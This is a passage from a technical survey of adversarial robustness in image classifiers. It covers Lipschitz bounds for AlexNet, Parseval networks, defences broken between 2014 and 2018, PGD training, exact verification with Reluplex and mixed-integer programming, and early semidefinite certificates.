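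Other activation functions contribute their own Lipschitz constants to the bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that the sigmoid's constant is ¼, where earlier work had used 1. For a network with two hidden sigmoid layers, like those in the MNIST experiments, using ¼ makes the bound 16 times smaller.

AlexNet also contains max-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its maximum. These layers can expand distances when their windows overlap, although Szegedy and colleagues argue that they can't, since every output is a copy of one input. AlexNet's windows are 3 by 3 and start two positions apart, so a single value can be the maximum of four windows at once. Raising it by $t$ then raises four outputs by $t$, which moves the layer's output by a distance of $2t$. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants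 of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) therefore derives a separate constant for max-pooling. AlexNet has three of these layers, so a rigorous version of the 2013 bound needs an extra factor of up to 8.

### The norm of a convolution

For a fully connected layer, $\|W\|$ is the norm of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and the matrix that describes this operation is enormous. AlexNet's second layer turns 96 channels of 27 by 27 values into 256 such channels, so its matrix would have about 13 billion entries, nearly all of them zeros or repeats.

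The Fourier transform avoids this matrix. It writes a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a filter that does the same thing everywhere turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, changing only its height and position. Each frequency can therefore be treated separately, using a small matrix that describes how the channels mix at that frequency. This matrix has a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The transform preserves lengths up to a fixed factor (Parseval's formula), so the norm of the whole convolution is the largest norm among these small matrices. An $n$-by-$n$ picture has $n^2$ of them (*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, 2024), which gives 729 matrices of size 256 by 96 in the example.

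This calculation is exact only if the picture wraps around at its edges. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that it fails when zeros surround the picture, as they do in most networks. The 2013 formula avoids this problem by taking the maximum over a continuous range of frequencies, which covers pictures of any size. A picture surrounded by zeros is a special case, so the result is still an upper bound.

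AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time. This makes groups of 16 frequencies indistinguishable, and the formula combines each group into one wider matrix. The scaling factor printed for this case seems to be wrong. A filter that copies every fourth pixel in each direction has norm 1, but the formula gives ¼. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their value for the first layer is a quarter of the correct one.

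### The values for AlexNet

| Layer | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

Szegedy and colleagues give the eight values but not their product, which is about 790,000. This product leaves out the contrast-normalisation layers, which divide activations by a measure of their overall size. Each of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\epsilon^{-\gamma}$, where $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the layer.

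Suppose AlexNet classifies a photograph with a margin of 10. The certified radius is then

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt2\times 790{,}000}\approx 0.000009 .$$

How this compares with the attack depends on the pixel scale. The group measured its perturbations with pixels between 0 and 1. AlexNet's input has 224 × 224 × 3 values, so the average distortion of 0.0065 is an $\ell_2$ distance of about 2.5. If the bounds were computed on the same scale, the attack distance is about 280,000 times the certified radius. If they were computed with brightness values from 0 to 255, the certified radius is another 255 times smaller in the attack's units. The corrections for max-pooling and for the first layer would reduce the radius further.

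The group concluded from the table that instability can appear as early as the first convolution, because that layer's bound, 2.75, is greater than 1. But the value for a single layer means little. Only a ReLU separates AlexNet's third and fourth convolutions, so halving all the weights and constants of the third and doubling the weights of the fourth leaves the network's scores unchanged but changes the two bounds from 7 and 7.5 to 3.5 and 15. The paper is more careful about the table as a whole, warning that large bounds don't imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". However, a small bound guarantees this only if it is small relative to the margins between scores. Dividing the last layer's weights and constants by a thousand makes the bound a thousand times smaller without changing any answer, but the margins shrink by the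 same factor. The certified radius depends on the ratio of margin to bound, and the paper never combines the two.

### Why the product is loose

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how the product can overshoot:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

The first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and $x_2$ by 1, so its norm is 10. The second layer has weights 1 and 10, with norm $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$, so the product bound is 100.5. The function is steepest where both inputs are positive. Its gradient there is (10, 10), so the true Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$.

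The bound is seven times too large because the first layer stretches most along $x_1$ while the second is most sensitive to the neuron fed by $x_2$. No perturbation can take full advantage of both. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_1)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, we can also write the function as

$$f(x)=10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Now the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 14.1, so the product bound is exact. The network still computes the same function, with its weights divided differently between the layers. One could look for the best division in a larger network. LipSDP, a later semidefinite method, does something similar by giving each neuron an adjustable weight.

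Rescaling cannot remove all of the slack. The function $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, and the product of the norms is at least 2 however we rescale the neurons. The bound is loose because it allows for both neurons being active at once, although no input activates both. In a large network, finding which combinations of neurons can be active together is very hard. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard even with two layers.

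They also estimate how much misalignment between layers might lower the bound. If each layer stretched mainly in one direction, and these directions were random, every activation layer would reduce the bound by a factor of about π. For five linear layers, the total reduction would be a factor of about 100, which they regard as the most one can hope for. Their own method, SeqLip, considers neighbouring layers in pairs and looks for the worst pattern of active neurons between them. On a trained AlexNet, it lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.45 million. The search is a heuristic for layers this large, so the lower figure is not strictly guaranteed to be an upper bound.

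*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares AlexNet's outputs for pairs of real images and gets a lower estimate of the constant, 0.00732. Two unrelated photographs rarely differ in the direction to which the network is most sensitive, and the study's scaling may differ from Scaman and Virmaux's. The gap between the two numbers therefore doesn't measure how loose the product is, but it does show that people knew little about the true value.

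### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, which they thought might improve accuracy on new images, but they didn't try it. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a training method that keeps the norm of every hidden layer close to 1, so that the product of the norms can't grow with depth.

Their method keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly perpendicular to one another and of length 1, which makes all its singular values close to 1. After every ordinary training step, they make a second, small correction:

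$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W .$$

This changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s-\beta s^3$. A value of 1 stays the same, larger values shrink and smaller ones grow (as long as $s$ is not extremely large). With $\beta=0.0003$, the setting for two of the datasets, one step reduces a singular value of 2 only to 1.9982, but training repeats the correction thousands of times.

In a one-dimensional convolution of width $2k+1$, each input value enters up to $2k+1$ windows, so Cisse and colleagues divide the output by $\sqrt{2k+1}$. This is cruder than the Fourier calculation but fast enough to use during training. A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, and the sum of two functions with constant 1 can have constant 2. Cisse and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a weighted average, with weights learned during training. Only the final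 layer has no such constraint, and ordinary weight decay limits the size of its weights.

They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32 colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of the loss gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1% or 2.2% of the image's norm. For adversarial training, they replaced half of each training batch with examples from the same kind of one-step attack.

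| Network | No attack | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard with adversarial training | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval with adversarial training | 96.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100, standard with adversarial training | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
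| CIFAR-100, Parseval with adversarial training | 80.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |

The Parseval constraint did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, and without adversarial training it helped against both attacks. But at the larger size, adversarial training alone did much better than the constraint alone, and on CIFAR-100 adding the constraint to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 points.

These figures don't certify robustness, and a single gradient step is a weak attack. Cisse and colleagues designed the network so that a Lipschitz certificate might be informative, but they didn't compute certified radii. That would have required measuring the norms of the trained layers, because training keeps them only approximately equal to 1.

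### A local bound for one hidden layer

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, computed certified radii for individual images. They objected to using the global Lipschitz constant, even if it could be computed exactly. An ideal classifier gives nearly constant scores within each class and changes sharply between classes. The global constant is determined by those sharp changes, however far they are from the image in question.

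They therefore bounded the gradient only inside a ball of radius $R$ around the image. Moving from $x$ to $x+\delta$ changes the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$ by the integral of $\nabla f_y-\nabla f_j$ along the way. If the length of this difference never exceeds $G_j(R)$ inside the ball, the lead can't vanish before the perturbation reaches length $(f_y(x)-f_j(x))/G_j(R)$ or leaves the ball. The certified radius is

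$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\;\min\Big\{R,\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{G_j(R)}\Big\}.$$

The certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius $R$, but a larger ball can include steeper regions, which increase $G$ and reduce the radius that can be certified. Suppose the lead over the only rival is 3, and $G$ is 1 for $R=2$, 1.25 for $R=2.4$ and 1.5 for $R=3$. Then $R=2$ and $R=3$ both certify a radius of 2, while $R=2.4$ certifies 2.4. A binary search finds the best $R$.

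The calculation of $G_j(R)$ for a network with one hidden layer uses a smooth version of the ReLU whose slope rises from 0 to 1. Inside the ball, the input to a neuron with weight vector $u$ can change by at most $R\|u\|_2$, so the neuron's slope stays within a known range. The squared length of the gradient difference is a sum over pairs of neurons, with each term proportional to the product of their slopes. Using the largest slopes in the positive terms and the smallest in the negative ones gives an upper bound. Neurons that stay switched off throughout the ball add almost nothing to this bound, whereas the global bound counts them in full.

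On networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, the global certificate averaged between 0.21 and 0.69 times the local one on MNIST, depending on the training method, and between 0.13 and 0.24 times on CIFAR-10. The local certificate was up to about eight times as large on average.

They also trained networks to have flatter margins by penalising the squared difference between the gradients of every two class scores at the training images. Unlike a penalty on each score's own gradient, this doesn't penalise scores that rise and fall together. On MNIST, the penalty improved the certificates and the resistance to attack, with similar or better test error. In one example, the attack needed a perturbation of length 2.6 to turn a 1 into an 8, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for networks trained with dropout or weight decay, and the altered digit looked like something between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, the certificates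 were not significantly better.

With more layers, the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation rises quickly. Hein and Andriushchenko trained a 32-layer residual network with their penalty, and the attack then needed perturbations two to three times as large, but they had no certificate for the network. They called tight lower bounds for deep networks a major open problem. Avant and Morgansen later computed local bounds for AlexNet layer by layer, leaving out neurons that no permitted perturbation can activate, and obtained certified radii orders of magnitude larger than those from the global product.

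Researchers could make such certificates useful for deep networks in two ways. They could find a tighter bound for a trained network by accounting for how its layers and neurons act together, or they could train the network so that even a simple bound is small. Parseval networks attempted the second approach, and later designs with Lipschitz-limited layers guarantee a small bound by construction.

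## Defences that were broken, 2014 to 2018

Few defences came with a robustness certificate like Hein and Andriushchenko's, and better attacks broke most of those without one. These failures led researchers to demand proofs of robustness.

### The fast gradient sign method and training against it

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a much faster attack from their linear explanation. If the loss $J$ is close to linear around an image $x$ with label $y$, the most damaging perturbation within a per-pixel limit $\varepsilon$ moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

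$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per image. For a linear classifier with two classes it finds the exact worst case. For a deep network it only approximates the worst case, but it works well. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ it gave one MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%.

Because the attack is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could run it at every training step. Their adversarial training minimises the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its perturbed version,

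$$\tfrac12 J(x,y)+\tfrac12 J(x',y),$$

and computes $x'$ afresh as the weights change. The error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a larger network's error on ordinary digits fell from 1.14% to 0.78%. Training on random changes of the same size left the error under attack at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbations mattered.

The figure of 17.9% comes from testing a single perturbation per image. The attack reads the gradient at the image itself and assumes that the loss keeps rising in that direction. Training can therefore lower the figure by making the network robust, or merely by making that one gradient misleading. Suppose the attacker can change one pixel by an amount $t$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is

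$$m(t)=1+t-30\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.05).$$

At $t=0$ the slope is 1, so the margin falls as the pixel gets darker. The fast gradient sign method therefore moves to $t=-0.1$, where the margin is still 0.9. But at $t=0.1$ the margin is $1.1-1.5=-0.4$, so the classifier is wrong. Flattening the gradient at the image doesn't help. If we remove the term $t$, the slope at the image is zero, but the margin at $t=0.1$ is $-0.5$.

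A PGD attack that starts from the image and takes small steps also moves in the wrong direction. If it starts from a random permitted point, it succeeds whenever that point lies above 0.05, which happens a quarter of the time. The probability that ten random starts all fail is about 6%.

Real networks behave like this too. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on fast-gradient examples with a large perturbation limit. The networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that the method produces and had no robustness against PGD. When the limit is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that the fast-gradient method, which takes only one step, works about as well as PGD.

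### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, set out to shrink the gradients themselves. A classifier usually turns its scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, here with an extra constant $T$ called the temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature. They then set the temperature back to 1 and used the second network as the classifier. Their attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, almost stopped working, and the gradients it relied on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported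 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made a distilled MNIST network give the wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), raised the success rate to 100%.

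| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, ordinary network | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Original attack, distilled network | 0.45% | 5.11% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, distilled network | 100% | 100% |
| Average $\ell_2$ perturbation, ordinary network | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| Average $\ell_2$ perturbation, distilled network | 2.2 | 0.60 |

Distillation blocked gradient-based attacks mostly by enlarging the network's scores. A network trained at $T=100$ learns scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by $T$. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute scores and found an average of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. If the correct class leads by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one, the distilled network gives a rival class a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, at temperature 1. The 32-bit numbers used can't represent anything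 positive below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. Dividing the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing any answer, because the order of the scores stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, distillation nearly doubled the perturbation an attacker needed, to 0.60, but that is still an average change of less than three brightness steps per colour value. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example that Carlini and Wagner could find. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by building adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and giving them to the distilled network. They couldn't explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they had rescaled the scores.

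Other defences were meant to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Carlini and Wagner's attack bypassed ten such methods.

### Nine defences at ICLR 2018

By 2018 it was standard to test a defence against attacks that take many gradient steps, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness, without a proof, against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine defences relied on missing or misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

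The table gives the accuracy under attack for the defences where they quote the original claim.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or reconstructing the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
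| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row stays the same until the pixel crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero or doesn't exist. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network as usual but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function with similar values. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough for an attack that takes many steps. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was weaker than adversarial training alone, probably because its designers had trained it against a weak attack.

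Random resizing and padding gives the attacker a different gradient every time. Its designers thought that attacking many random choices at once was computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random transformations and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend uses a model of natural images to clean up the picture before classifying it. This involves a long chain of computations, which keeps the attacker from getting useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues replaced that chain with a simple approximation when computing the gradient.

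One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers hadn't proposed it as a defence. The attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded, as Defense-GAN still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly. Athalye and colleagues showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN would fail if it were implemented perfectly, and that imperfections in the actual implementation stopped their strongest attack.

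They also listed five warning signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the network does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed;
- random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
- a larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

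Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign in its designers' own tests, where adversarial examples made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67% and the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access could have used those examples, so the direct attack can't have been close to the worst case.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that defences that add random noise inside the network can appear robust because their gradients are poor, yet show none of the signs.

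### PGD training

The defence that held up best was also the simplest to state. Mądry and colleagues choose the weights $\theta$ to minimise the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For each training image, PGD starts from a random permitted point and searches for the perturbation with the highest loss. An ordinary training step then updates the weights using the perturbed image. If PGD found the true maximum and the loss were smooth, Danskin's theorem would guarantee that this step reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

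On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, the network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under a PGD attack with 40 steps and one start, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under the strongest one. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on ordinary photographs after standard training. Robustness also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image.

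They had some reason to believe that PGD comes close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images, and the final losses were similar, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also published their code and invited others to attack the networks. Athalye and colleagues, who had broken seven other defences, couldn't push the accuracy below the claimed figure and found none of the warning signs they looked for.

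This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, which Mądry and colleagues acknowledge may exist. In the one-pixel example, a quarter of the starting points led to the error. If reaching an error required ten pixels all to start in the right quarter of their range, about one random start in a million would succeed, and a search with 100,000 starts would miss the error about nine times out of ten.

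### What a proof would settle

Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does. Testing a defence against attacks cannot show this, but a certificate does for perturbations up to a given size.

The weak point of these defences is the assumed limit on the size of a change. If an MNIST digit has a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. This change has $\ell_2$ size $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ and $\ell_\infty$ size 1, far above the $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.1 to 0.3 usually used for MNIST defences, yet a person would hardly notice it. A white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black background also has $\ell_\infty$ size 1. Someone who wants to fool a camera can use a visible patch like this or turn the object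 slightly.

Raising the limit does not solve the problem. Mądry and colleagues note that with a limit above 0.5 per pixel, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that when Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was retrained with limits up to 1, training failed above 0.3. The same study attacked the network with perturbations measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Athalye and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gives only limited protection in other norms. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), concludes that PGD training protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training.

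A proof can in principle cover other changes if someone can describe them mathematically. But nobody has an exact description of all the pictures that look the same to a person.

### The first exact answers

For a ReLU network, the worst case within a limit can in principle be computed exactly. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we fix which ones are on, the network is linear and we can use a linear program to find the worst input. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check.

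*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided checking most of these cases. Its algorithm extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repairs the mismatch later, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for a ReLU that has needed five repairs. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

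Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 of the networks took about 110 hours in total, and the solver timed out on the other four. The time rose steeply with the perturbation limit. For one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds at a limit of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. The proofs weren't completely secure, because the solver used floating-point arithmetic and Katz and colleagues couldn't rule out rounding errors.

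Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on small MNIST networks. If the input $t$ of a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $s$ satisfies

$$s\ge0,\quad s\ge t,\quad s\le u\,a,\quad s\le t-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $s=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $s=t$. A mixed-integer solver searches over the values of $a$ and discards groups of cases at a time. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the LP relaxation, which is fast but inexact. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the perturbation limit needs no variable $a$, so the running time depends mainly on how many ReLUs have inputs that can change sign.

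The table gives per-image averages for four MNIST networks at a limit of 0.1. LP training is Wong and Kolter's linear-programming defence, and SDP training is a semidefinite-programming defence.

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Time | Error found by PGD | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, LP training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% |
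| Fully connected, PGD training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Fully connected, SDP training | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% |

The table gives a range where the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. The 4.38% was the first exact worst-case error computed for an MNIST classifier at this perturbation limit.

These results support PGD training more than they undermine it. The convolutional network trained with PGD provably classifies at least 92.8% of the test images correctly under any perturbation within this limit. But the PGD attack missed some adversarial examples, and the gap between the error it finds and the exact error can be much wider at larger limits. On an LP-trained network with a limit of 0.4, PGD found an error of 39.2%, while the exact error was 49.0%.

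The two convolutional networks have the same layout, but the one trained with PGD took nearly 40 times as long to check. Tjeng and colleagues also checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs in an average of 15 seconds per image. LP training had made this network easy to check, but it misclassified 73% of ordinary test images. The solver could therefore handle large networks only if their training had made them easy to check.

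Faster methods computed only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and these bounds were too loose for most other networks. On small MNIST networks, the best such bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm was less than half the true distance. A bound that took somewhat more computation could still be useful. On the SDP-trained network, a semidefinite bound had already certified 372 images on which the exact solver ran out of time.

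## The first semidefinite certificate, January 2018

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used semidefinite programming to bound the damage that any attack within a per-pixel limit can do to a network with one hidden layer. They then trained a network to keep that bound small. The paper appeared at ICLR 2018, which also accepted the nine unproven defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. It responded to the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 and the failure of later defences, including defensive distillation and training on fast-gradient examples. To end this arms race, Raghunathan and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented.

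They mistakenly credit the per-pixel limit to the 2013 paper. In that paper, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation and did not limit the change to each pixel, except by requiring the result to be a valid image. The per-pixel limit appears a year later, in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

### From the gradient to a quadratic problem

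Take an image $x$ of class $y$ and a wrong class $j$, and write $g(x)=f_j(x)-f_y(x)$ for the lead of the wrong class. This is negative as long as the classifier prefers $y$, and the attacker wants to make it positive. With one hidden layer,

$$g(x)=v^\top\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $W$ holds the weights of the hidden layer, and $v$ is the difference between the weights that classes $j$ and $y$ give to the hidden neurons.

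The fast gradient sign method predicts the effect of a perturbation $\delta$ from the gradient at $x$ alone, which can be badly wrong if the gradient changes nearby. Raghunathan and colleagues add up the gradient along the whole straight path from $x$ to $x+\delta$, which gives the exact effect:

$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)+\int_0^1\nabla g(x+\tau\delta)^\top\delta\,d\tau .$$

No pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$, so the integrand is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, and it follows that

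$$g(x+\delta)\le g(x)+\varepsilon\max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla g(\tilde x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\tilde x$ ranges over all permitted versions of the image. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere and the bound is exact.

In the earlier one-pixel example against the fast gradient sign method, the margin was $1+t-30\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.05)$. Its slope is 1 at the image, which sent the attack the wrong way, and −29 once $t$ exceeds 0.05. The new bound applies the steepest slope over the whole distance $\varepsilon=0.1$, which gives a minimum margin of $1-2.9=-1.9$, while the real minimum is −0.4. The bound is pessimistic, but it can't certify an input that has an adversarial example, even when the gradient at the image is misleading.

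The steepest gradient near an image is itself too hard to compute. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla g(x)=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,\sigma'(Wx),$$

where $\sigma'(Wx)$ lists the slopes of the hidden neurons, 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. The image affects the gradient only through these slopes. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore let every slope $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not any image could produce that combination:

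$$\max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla g(\tilde x)\|_1\;\le\;\max_{s\in[0,1]^m}\|W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s\|_1\;=\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden neurons and $d$ is the number of pixels. In the last expression, $t_k$ is 1 if pixel $k$ gets brighter and −1 if it gets darker. Choosing the best sign for every pixel gives the sum of absolute values.

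This is a quadratic problem much like MAXCUT. It contains only products of two variables, and its maximum occurs at a corner, where every neuron is fully on or off. With 500 neurons there are $2^{500}$ on-off patterns to compare. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that even approximating the maximum to arbitrary accuracy is hard.

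Because the slopes range freely, the last expression no longer contains the image or the permitted region around it. It therefore bounds how fast $g$ can change anywhere in the input space, which makes it an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant of $g$ for changes measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global constants applies to it, because a steep region far from the image loosens the bound.

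### One semidefinite program per pair of classes

To apply the MAXCUT relaxation, we need variables that run from −1 to 1. Replacing each slope $s_i$ with $(1+s_i)/2$ turns the problem into

$$\max_{s\in[-1,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\tfrac12\,t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,(\mathbf 1+s).$$

Now put the number 1, the pixel signs and the slopes into one vector $z=(1,t,s)$. Every term of the objective is a product of two entries of $z$, so we can write the objective as $\tfrac14 z^\top Mz$, with a symmetric matrix $M$ built from the weights. Lifting replaces $zz^\top$ with a matrix $P$ and drops the rank condition, exactly as in the three-variable example:

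$$g(x+\delta)\le g(x)+\varepsilon S,\qquad S=\tfrac14\max_{P\succeq0,\;P_{ii}\le1}\langle M,P\rangle .$$

The notation $\langle M,P\rangle$ means the sum of the products of corresponding entries. (As printed in the paper, $M$ pairs the number 1 with the slopes, although the formula above requires it to be paired with the pixel signs. Wang and colleagues give the matrix correctly.)

The number $S$ depends only on the weights, so we can compute it once for each pair of classes and use it for every image. Ten classes require only 45 computations, because reversing a pair leaves $S$ unchanged if we also reverse all the pixel signs. An image has a certificate if its correct class leads each rival by more than $\varepsilon$ times the $S$ of that pair. If the lead over the only close rival is 3 and $S=20$, changing each pixel by less than 0.15 can't change the classifier's answer.

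Raghunathan and colleagues used a standard solver on an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. It took about 10 minutes per pair of digits, or around 8 hours for the whole network. After that, checking an image only requires running the network on it and comparing the leads with 45 stored numbers.

### A network with two neurons

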